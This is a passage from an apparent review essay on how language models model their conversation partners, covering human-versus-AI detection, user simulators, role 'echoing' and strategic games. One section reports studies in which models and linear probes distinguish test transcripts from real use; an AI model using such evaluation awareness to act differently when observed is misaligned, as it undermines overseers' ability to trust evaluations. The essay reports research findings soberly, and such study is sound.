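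Telling people from machines is easier for the best models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from an earlier experiment in which people questioned a human and an AI for five minutes. Judges had to decide which transcript in each pair involved the human. Some of the AI systems had instructions to behave like an introverted, nerdy student.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
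|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human questioners | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The models did better than people, but they may have seen text from the older AI systems in their training data. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, did better still, at 89.4%. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on whether the task measures theory of mind. The effect of the persona also suggests that Claude and GPT-5.5 relied heavily on how an AI usually sounds.

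Two studies of group conversations found that people were better than models at telling AIs from humans. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a game in which some players were AIs. Models that read the records beat chance but did much worse than people, and many were barely better than a rule that called every player human. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI examiners did worse than the 17 human participants, even though the AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's.

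A model's partner may also be a researcher or a program testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

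Writing style influenced these judgements too. All six models in a side experiment judged transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, regardless of who had been talking to it. The main test asked the models directly about each transcript, so it doesn't show how often they consider the question on their own.

Some of this information is present inside the network. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on a model's hidden states can distinguish tests from real use, even though nobody trained the model to make the distinction. Garg's warning also applies here, because test prompts often have recognisable wording.

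### What the user knows

A model can know that a user is a retired teacher, or a program, without knowing what that user has understood. Common ground is what both parties to a conversation know and know that they share. The baker and the chatbot both see "200" on the screen, but they are using different scales. They could continue for some time without noticing, because neither can tell from the number alone which scale the other is using.

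People prevent such mistakes by checking ("Is your oven in Celsius?"), asking for clarification ("Do you mean the top or the inside?") and acknowledging what they have heard ("OK, 200 Celsius"). A good question suggests that the speaker has noticed a gap between what each side knows. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared logs of people talking to each other with logs of people talking to chatbots. The models were three times less likely than people to initiate a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of this kind also predicted trouble later in the conversation.

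These ratios depend partly on the conversations being compared. The human dialogues were about tasks such as booking a hotel, which nobody can finish without asking for dates, while many requests to a chatbot need no questions. The difference is still large, and it matters most when users leave out something important.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested how models perform when a user reveals a request gradually. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user gave one at a time. A user might first ask for a dinner recipe, then mention that it is for six people, then that one of them is vegetarian. Across six kinds of task, models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so the rewording introduced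 by splitting the instructions was not the main cause.

The researchers ran each task repeatedly and measured both aptitude and unreliability. *Aptitude* is how well a model does in its best runs, taken as the 90th percentile of its scores. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell only a little, while unreliability rose sharply. Models could often still complete a task given in pieces, but their results varied far more from run to run. They tended to make assumptions early, attempt a full answer and then rely on that answer even after the user had given them new information.

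Real users may not reveal one detail per message, so Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. Both models they tested got lost even with two pieces.

Simulated users may also be too helpful. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, point out that a chatbot playing a user tends to write clear, cooperative messages, while people put in little effort and phrase things oddly. They trained a model on real users' messages and had it bring coding and maths problems to GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of them, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may cope better. The trained model may also have left out details that a real person would eventually have supplied.

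When a model answers at once, it treats the first message as the complete request, which is some evidence that it doesn't represent what the user has yet to say. The later errors may instead come from a failure to revise its own work, since its early answer stays in the transcript and the model may continue from it as it would from any other text. A model might also represent that a detail is missing and answer anyway, especially if training on user approval has made it less likely to ask questions.

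Asking more questions would not prove that a model tracks the user's knowledge, since it might ask everyone the same ones. A better test would be to give the model the same request with and without a crucial detail and check whether it asks for the detail only when it is missing.

### This user or this kind of user?

Most of the traits that researchers have read from hidden states are categories, so a model could infer them through stereotypes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examined conversations with real people whose traits were known. Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, guessed these traits from the text. For most of them, it did no better than a baseline that always picked the most common group. On education, its F₁ score was 33.0, compared with 59.7 for the baseline. It beat the baseline on gender, 58.6 to 49.8.

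Linear probes on smaller Gemma and Llama models did somewhat better, at least in some of the later layers. But as the study's title suggests, a probe can detect the topic of a conversation rather than a trait of the user. A probe that predicts "older" from a question about pensions will be right fairly often, but wrong for a 25-year-old asking on a grandparent's behalf.

People also rely on stereotypes when they meet a stranger, but they can drop them when the stranger corrects them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using conversations that contained stereotyped cues, such as a preference for beer as a sign that the user is a man. Models inferred traits from these cues. For some groups, they gave too little weight to the user's own statements, and the inference persisted even after the user explicitly claimed a different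 identity. Steering the hidden states towards the stated identity reduced the problem.

Holmov and colleagues found that much of a model's guess about a user is the same for every user. In the three models they studied, the user vectors for different conversations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to the overall mean of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). They estimate that only about 20% of the representation varies from user to user. The shared part describes a default user, whom the probes classified as a middle-income European man with good intentions and no strong politics or emotions. The models' confidence in these assumptions was low, except for the good intentions.

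The part that does vary carries some signal. The three models arranged their users in similar ways, and after a simple rotation, one model's user vector could transfer that model's guess about the user to another model. When the two models' guesses had differed, the second model's guess changed to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. But models that had learned the same stereotypes from similar training data would also produce matching guesses, so this doesn't show that they had learned much about individuals.

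The results on famous users come closest to showing a model of one particular person. Zhong and colleagues found that Askell had a stronger and more consistent effect on Claude's response than invented people with the same employer, so her job alone can't explain the effect. However, the experiment supplied little more than a name and an affiliation, so the relevant information must have come largely from text about her in the training data, and few users are so well documented.

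For everyone else, the evidence mostly supports the view that models assume a default user and adjust that assumption using cues about the type of person. Such guesses can still be useful, but none of the 13 traits that Holmov and colleagues studied covers what a user believes about the task.

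## Predicting the user's next message

A user's next message depends on what the user knows, wants and has misunderstood, so predicting it is a natural test of a partner model. After telling our baker what oven temperature to use, a chatbot might predict thanks, a question about the tin or, an hour later, a complaint about a pale loaf. Chatbots don't normally show these predictions, but researchers can see them by having the chatbot write the user's turn as well.

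### Writing the user's turn

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, made this into a test called user-turn generation. They give a model a question, *q*, and the model writes an answer, *a*, as usual. They then add the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue. If *M* is the model and *u* is the message it writes,

*u* = *M*([*q*; *a*])

The brackets mean that the model reads the question and the answer as one text. It isn't told to imagine a user, so it writes whatever its training has made likely to come next. In a second version, the question and answer come from a real conversation.

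Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judges whether the message is a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacts to or builds on specific content in the conversation. It also labels the message's type, such as a repeated question or a new task. A model's genuine follow-up rate is the share of its messages that pass.

In one successful case, GLM-4.7 wrote a short and a long cover letter for a software job at Google. Then, writing as the user, it replied, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further." In a typical failure, Qwen3.5-27B was asked how many of 20 arm-wrestling opponents John lost to if he beat 80% of them. It correctly answered 4, but the message it then wrote as the user repeated the problem word for word.

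Human annotators, who did not know which model had written each message, agreed with the judge 90.5% of the time about whether it was genuine. Two judges who reject most messages will often agree by luck, which the kappa statistic corrects for:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.726, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. The annotators and the judge agreed on the message type only 58.5% of the time, so the type labels are less reliable.

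### What the models wrote

The researchers tested 11 open-weight models: eight from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The questions came from five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) and IFBench (precise instructions to follow).

The main runs used a temperature of 0, so the model always chose the most probable next token. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 41% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 96.8% for the largest (397 billion), but none of the eight Qwen3.5 models had a follow-up rate above 1% on the same problems. Higher accuracy did not mean more follow-ups across model families either. On GPQA Diamond, the gpt-oss models wrote genuine follow-ups 17% to 21% of the time, while the largest Qwen model answered more questions correctly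 but had a follow-up rate of 0.5%.

At temperature 1, the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. With this sampling, Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 0% to 22% on GSM8K and from 1.5% to 35.9% on GPQA Diamond. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K. Bigger Qwen models still had no consistent advantage. On IFBench, the largest reached 43.7%, but the smallest reached 27.7%, close to the 27B model's 30.7%.

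Each family had its own typical failure. The table gives the most common types of message across the five benchmarks.

| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again, or more of it | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Plans for answering the question | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A fragment or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
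| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

To check that the measure responds to the assistant's answer, the researchers altered the answer in two ways. First, they cut off its last quarter, with a minimum of 25 tokens. On GSM8K, this raised GLM-4.7's follow-up rate from about 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer." The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0% to 24.2%, but Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at 0%.

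Adding a question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of a complete answer raised gpt-oss-120b's rate on IFBench from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7's rate hardly moved, although 99% of its messages changed. Only 6.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's messages changed, so at temperature 0 they seem to have depended little on the answer the model was supposed to react to.

Some of the messages that passed don't read like a user's. In one example from gpt-oss-120b, the assistant's answer lists chemical compounds to check, and the "user" works through one of them, beginning "We need to decide if". The judge accepted this because it builds on specific content, but it looks like the assistant continuing its own reasoning. This is more likely when the answer breaks off halfway. Part of gpt-oss's lead may therefore come from confusing the two roles. Its scores also depended heavily on the judge. On real medical conversations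 from HealthBench, gpt-oss-120b's rate was 21.2% with an earlier, more lenient judge and 4.8% with GPT-5.4 mini.

### Do low rates mean that a partner model is missing?

Temperature 0 makes the models look worse than they are. A user can react to an answer in many ways but can repeat a question word for word in only one. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to repeating the question and 60% to reacting, divided equally among ten opening words such as "Thanks", "Why" and "Can". At temperature 0 it will repeat the question every time, because each opening word for a reaction has a probability of only 6%. The rates at temperature 1 better reflect the total probability the model assigns to a reaction, and for Qwen3.5-27B they are well above zero.

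Real users may have nothing to add either. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ThoughtTrace* that over 60% of conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT logs, consist of one message and one reply. Someone who has the right answer to a maths problem may well leave or bring up the next problem, which the judge would count as a failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report how often people would write a genuine follow-up to the same answers. Even if people rarely would, that wouldn't explain the Qwen models' failures, because the models mostly repeated the old problem and rarely posed a new one.

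A more likely explanation is that nobody trained the models to write the user's next message. If post-training mostly uses single questions with single answers, the text after a user marker is usually an opening question. Developers also commonly train a model only on the assistant's part of each example, so it may get no practice at writing user messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that such training may explain the low rates, but they regard it as what the test should reveal.

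That is reasonable if the aim is to describe a model's default behaviour. It doesn't show that the model lacks information about the user's likely reaction, since, as they also point out, hidden states may contain information that never appears in the text. How often a model writes a follow-up also depends on the context. Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups to 36.7% of the HealthBench conversations, but to no more than 2% of the questions from IFBench and GPQA Diamond. The model can therefore produce a user's reaction when the context looks like a conversation, and further training on multi-turn exchanges made such reactions more common.

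### Asking for the prediction

A more direct test is to ask a model what the user will write next. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance*, did this with real conversations to improve the suggested questions that some chatbots offer. A language model scored how well the predictions matched the intent of the real message. On four datasets, GLM-4.6 scored between 37.8% and 56.1%, and Qwen3-Max between 39.0% and 53.1%.

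These models are closely related to the ones that mostly failed at user-turn generation. The comparison is indirect, because the models are not the same and an intent-matching score measures something different from a follow-up rate. Still, it suggests that such models can often anticipate the gist of the next message when asked, even if they don't produce it by default.

Two models trained to imitate users mostly did worse than the ordinary chat models. Wang and colleagues concluded from the output that these models had learned how users write at the expense of what users want. In their own method, a model arranges the conversation as a tree of goals and subgoals, then predicts whether the user will extend an existing branch or start a new one. An 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on this kind of reasoning scored between 51% and 61%.

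A model can correctly predict a user's next message and still miss what the user thinks. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models while privately noting why they sent each message and how they felt about each reply. In one conversation, a user asked for help preparing for a trip. The user's notes showed an anxious, inexperienced traveller who found the reply generic and thought it had overlooked the conference they were attending. Their next message just asked for a structured breakdown, without mentioning this dissatisfaction.

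GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then had to predict these users' next messages. Their predictions averaged 21.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the real messages, and 30.6 when the models had access to the users' notes. Claude improved the most with the notes, from 21.3 to 35.5. The models also had to infer each user's private reaction to a reply. They averaged 2.54 out of 5, even though they could see the user's next message if there was one.

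It is hard to tell how poor these scores are, because several next messages may be equally reasonable and no people attempted the same predictions for comparison. Some of the improvement may also be trivial, since a note such as "too long" almost reveals the next request. But the pattern resembles GPT-5.4's results at hide-and-seek, where it chose well when it was given the opponent's beliefs and gained little from trying to infer them. Jin and colleagues also found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the users' notes but only 450 in their messages, so a system that predicted every message perfectly could still miss more than half of those cases.

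### Models that play the user

Testing a chatbot in long conversations with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a user simulator, a model that plays the human user. The simulator is usually an ordinary chat model instructed to behave like a user with a particular goal.

Naous and colleagues found that chat models have trouble staying in the user's role. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model playing the user should not supply it, because a user who needed to ask wouldn't know. GPT-4o stayed in role only 39% of the time, while the smaller and weaker GPT-4o mini did so 80% of the time. Chat models playing the user also rarely ended a conversation when the real user had.

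Results like these support the claim, which Naous and colleagues make in their discussion, that a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulator. They also conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but the evidence for that is more mixed. GPT-4o mini was also better than GPT-4o at sticking to the user's original goal, but GPT-4o varied its wording more and copied less from its instructions. Llama-3-8B was worse than a model with 1 billion parameters at staying in role but better at sticking to the goal.

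Their alternative was UserLM-8b, the trained user model with which GPT-4o had solved fewer coding and maths problems. To train it, they took 343,951 conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarize what each user wanted, without the details. The model learned to write each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker after the assistant's last reply. They measured how well it predicted real users by its perplexity:

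PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | earlier text))

Here *N* is the number of tokens that users wrote, and *P* is the probability the model gave each one. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3 on conversations it had not seen, compared with 21.4 for the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method worked better when training started from a pretrained network instead of a finished assistant.

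However, low perplexity does not prove that a model has a good partner model. User messages contain typos and missing punctuation, and many are short, so a model can improve its score by learning how users in general write without learning anything about what a particular user believes.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulators with people. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. In the benchmark's 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 simulators played the same customers with the same agent.

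For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulator's value, *M*, with the human value, *H*:

score = 100 · 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7 out of 100. An overall index combines such scores with measures of whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people and whether the simulator rates the conversations as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

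Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. They were more polite than people, gave more details at once and were less likely to blame the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent being tested did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM-8b's difficulty in following complex instructions, not to realistic behaviour. GPT-4o's lower scores with UserLM-8b as the user may also be partly due to the small model explaining its task badly.

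Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found similar differences in everyday chats. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2, told simply to act as a human user, wrote 659, and UserLM-8b wrote 90. Simulated users generally revealed more about their supposed lives and gave much more positive feedback.

Some of this cooperativeness comes from the instructions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends a conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it cannot lose patience and leave, even if the underlying model could predict that a real customer would. But better instructions may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5 mini's instructions to reflect their findings about people, some features became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

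### Disagreeing like a user

A simulator could match all these averages and still react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. The real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

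Huang summarizes the difference as a stance gap:

*D* = (*S*_challenge − *S*_endorse) − (*R*_challenge − *R*_endorse)

Here *S* and *R* are the rates at which simulated and real users push back. For Luna, *D* was about −0.12, so the assistant's stance changed Luna's pushback rate by 12 percentage points less than it changed that of real users. A simulator that pushed back too often by the same amount in both cases would have a *D* of zero.

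Luna's disagreement depended much more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

| The assistant's position | Real users pushed back | Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The most revealing example is in the last row, where a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole because an outside observer would have to wait forever to see it happen. The assistant agreed that the observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the user, wrote that the infinite time is an artefact of the coordinates, which contradicts the user's belief.

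The simulator should have continued from the user's belief but used the facts instead, like a child who points to the box because the chocolate is there. GPT-5 almost never made this error when asked where a character would look for an object, so doing well on such questions may not carry over to playing a person with a mistaken view.

Some caution is necessary because language models labelled both the reactions and the correctness of each position. Luna also often answered a challenge with "I meant…" and restated its request. The main measure did not count these replies as pushing back, but a closer reading suggested that about half of them were disagreement. Counting that half would shrink the stance gap to between −0.08 and −0.05.

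The problem varies by model. GPT-6.1 Sol's stance gap was only −0.04. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also responded to the assistant's stance about as much as real users did, though they pushed back far too often overall. Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This reduced how often it objected to incorrect endorsements from 56.6% to 41.3%, still several times the human rate.

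### Slipping into the partner's role

Models can also lose their role when they talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents negotiating as customer and seller. They define echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, an agent assigned to book a hotel room began to write like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted it without pointing out the error.

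In more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel rooms, cars and business supplies, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Echoing began on average between the seventh and eighth turns. About 93% of conversations still ended with a completed task, so checking only for a completed booking or sale would not have revealed the problem.

Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success didn't solve the problem either, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed above 60% with every version of the instructions. Making agents state their role in every message worked better, reducing echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models that used this format.

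Echoing is not good evidence that an agent lacks information about its partner. An agent that writes convincingly as a hotel has some idea of what a hotel would write, but it has lost track of its own role. This would explain why a reminder in each message helps more than extra reasoning. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, possibly because the training data contain more examples of models working for a business. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it played a user and answered its own question. The echoing study used only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at keeping to their roles.

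## Acting on a prediction: games, planning and everyday judgement

A chatbot that predicts a baker's complaint about a pale loaf still has to choose a helpful reply. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with simple games, because they can calculate the best move exactly and compare it with the model's. In other tests, models have to predict what a mistaken person will do, change what someone believes, or coordinate with a partner they can't talk to.

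### Prediction loss and regret

Riemer and colleagues use the term *literal theory of mind* for the ability to predict what another agent will do. They score it by the distance between what the partner did over *n* rounds and what the model predicted:

literal loss = *D*(*φ*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), *φ*(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ))

Here *a* stands for the partner's actual actions and *â* for the predicted ones. The function *φ* determines what the prediction is about. It can leave the actions as they are or translate them into something more abstract, such as the intentions behind them. *D* is the distance measure. In the paper's experiments, *φ* leaves the actions unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

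*Functional theory of mind* is their term for adapting one's own actions well to a particular partner. They measure it by regret, which adds up what the player missed in each round:

regret = Σ (*o*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

In round *t*, *o*ₜ is the reward the best possible response would have earned, and *r*ₜ is the reward the player earned.

Suppose a partner plays Rock in every round of Rock, Paper, Scissors, where a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response is Paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses evenly among the three moves wins, ties and loses equally often, so their average reward is ⅓ · 1 + ⅓ · 0 + ⅓ · (−1) = 0. Their regret is 1 point per round, even if they correctly predicted every Rock.

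A player who always picks Paper would have no regret against a partner who always picks Rock, without having adapted to anyone. Riemer and colleagues therefore propose checking the task itself by taking the best response to one partner and using it against the others. Always playing Paper has a regret of 0 per round against constant Rock, 1 against constant Paper and 2 against constant Scissors. The average is 1, the same as for random play, so only a player who adapts can do well across all the partners.

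### Good predictions, poor play

The researchers had language models play 100 rounds against partners who always made the same move. In separate prompts, they asked the models to predict the partner's next move. They then calculated what the regret would have been if the model had always chosen the best reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
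|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

The table-based learner is a short program that records how well each move has worked and soon settles on the best one. Llama-2 70B predicted moves almost as accurately as this program but played barely better than chance.

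Llama-2 may not have made a prediction when it chose its move, since the predictions came from separate prompts. The researchers tested this explanation by putting the prediction into the prompt. Mixtral was given predictions that were 92% accurate, and following them would have given a regret of 0.119, but its actual regret was 0.643. The researchers also gave Llama-3 70B the partner's actual next move. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest reward. Both are worse than the regret of the table-based learner, which had to discover the partner's habit for itself. Removing the table of payoffs from the prompt lowered Llama-3's regret further, to 0.103, so the model was apparently not using the payoffs to work out its reply. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the difficulty of reasoning over long prompts.

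Mixing the three moves evenly is the game's Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit a player who does it. Riemer and colleagues accept that such caution makes sense against an ideal opponent, but point out that chatbots mostly deal with people, who are not ideal opponents and often want to cooperate. Caution also had no purpose in the runs that supplied the partner's next move, because the player had nothing to guard against.

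The distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of the reasoning model R1, showed the opposite pattern, but it played less well against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depend on what the player has just done. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.906 against this partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal scores higher in a single round but lasting cooperation scores higher overall, it predicted 88.9% of the partner's moves but had a regret of 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the table-based learner. Predicting one move ahead is not enough against such a partner, because the player's own move affects what the partner does next.

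All these models are now of historical interest, and their results don't show how well current models adapt.

### Opponents that reason about the player

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can beat an opponent that always plays Rock by counting its moves. Newer studies make the opponent's reasoning matter by using recursive programs called *k*-ToM opponents, where *k* is the depth at which the program reasons about the other player.

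In the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's points are the reverse. Suppose that the program is hiding and that the seeker has mostly looked on the left:

- A ToM0 hider estimates how often the seeker looks left and hides on the right. It doesn't consider that the seeker may be learning too.
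- A ToM1 hider treats the seeker as a ToM0 learner. If it has mostly hidden on the right, it infers that the seeker now expects this and will look there, so it hides on the left.
- A ToM2 hider allows for a seeker who reasons at either of these depths. It estimates which is more likely from the seeker's moves, and chooses its reply accordingly.

The number of values needed to describe an opponent's state grows quickly with the depth of its theory of mind. In the version that Xie and colleagues used, a ToM0 opponent requires two values and a ToM2 opponent requires 37.

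A player does best by reasoning one level deeper than the opponent. Reasoning deeper than that can hurt the player as much as not reasoning deeply enough, because the player then prepares for a clever move that a simple opponent won't make. A good player therefore has to find out how deeply this particular opponent reasons, so the game tests the player's partner model.

These programs also let researchers check a model's beliefs directly. After each round, the program's state contains *b*, the probability it assigns to the player choosing a given place, and *q*, the probability that the program will choose that place itself. Researchers can ask a model for either number and compare its answer with the true value.

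### GPT-5 against opponents of different depths

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, each opponent reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 and played 40 rounds. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z for the models because models tend to favour some of the usual names.

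GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. As the opponents reasoned more deeply, people's scores fell slightly and those of DeepSeek's chat model fell a lot, but GPT-5's rose.

The researchers estimated how deeply each player was reasoning by fitting a cognitive model to the players' choices. This model infers, round by round, what level the player seems to think the opponent is at. By this estimate, GPT-5 most often reasoned exactly one level above its opponent, whichever opponent it faced, while people clearly did so only against the level-0 opponent.

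Results were closer in the other game, the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee against a program that reasoned at level 2. GPT-5 earned an average of 0.533 per round and people earned 0.545, which is not a significant difference.

GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, because it shirked in 95% of rounds. When it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its earnings rose to 0.556. The same prompt helped DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. The prompt more likely helped these two models by making them less repetitive, since accurate predictions can't be the main reason for their gains. DeepSeek changed its choice in 39% of rounds with the prompt but in only 0.4% without it, and a learning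 employer can easily exploit such repetition.

The comparison with people was uneven. People had three or four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and could read the last ten rounds in the prompt. GPT-5 also reasoned at medium effort before answering. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that only the models could see past outcomes.

The estimates of depth are less certain than the scores. The cognitive model found no clear belief about the opponent's level in 45% of rounds, and players who adapted correctly by this measure did not reliably score higher. But GPT-5's scores are good evidence of adaptation on their own, because no single fixed strategy is likely to beat three opponents who reason differently.

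### GPT-5.4 and the opponent's beliefs

Xie and colleagues measured more than points. They gave GPT-5.4 records of ten-round games and asked for the probability *q* that the opponent would choose a given place next. In one condition, it also had to report *b*, what the opponent expected of the other player. They scored the answers by mean squared error:

MSE = (1/*N*) Σ (reported probability − true probability)²

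GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 that answering "50%" every time would have produced. Writing down a belief before forecasting the next move made no clear difference to the forecast's error, which was 0.059 with the written belief and 0.064 without it.

The records did contain useful information. A predictor that the researchers had trained on other games used them to forecast the next move with an error of 0.019. The predictor had practised with these opponents, so the comparison doesn't show how well an untrained reader could do.

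Replacing GPT-5.4's own estimate of *b* with the true value greatly improved its choices and cut its forecasting error from 0.043 to 0.015. True beliefs also led to much better choices than beliefs copied from other games, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt. GPT-5.4 could calculate the opponent's next-move probabilities almost exactly once it had the opponent's learning rules, so difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain its poor inferences.

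Using a supplied belief takes little reasoning in this game. If a hider expects the seeker to look left, it will probably hide on the right. GPT-5.4 could do this, but its poor reports show that it had trouble working out the belief.

### Why both results can be true

GPT-5 could match its depth to an opponent's, while the later GPT-5.4 couldn't report what an opponent believed. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A model can earn points in a two-choice game with poor forecasts, because a player earns the most by knowing which choice the opponent is more likely to make. If the true probability of "left" is 55%, a forecast of 95% leads to the correct move, while a forecast of 45% leads to the wrong one despite being much more accurate.

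A player may also exploit an opponent without representing its beliefs. A program that reasons at a fixed depth responds to the player's moves in regular patterns, and GPT-5 could have learned some of them, for example that the opponent often plays Q after GPT-5 plays J. The cognitive model of Sohail and colleagues uses only the choices as data, so it could classify such pattern learning as deep reasoning.

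The two models also had different opportunities to learn. GPT-5 played its own games, so it could try a move and see how the opponent reacted. GPT-5.4 read records of games that its answers couldn't affect, with at most nine completed rounds to learn from.

So GPT-5 can have functional theory of mind in these games, as Riemer and colleagues define it, but neither study shows that it does this by tracking beliefs. Researchers could test this by having one model play these opponents live and report the opponent's belief after every round. If the reports were accurate and altering them made the model play worse, belief tracking would be the better explanation.

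### Training a model to play better

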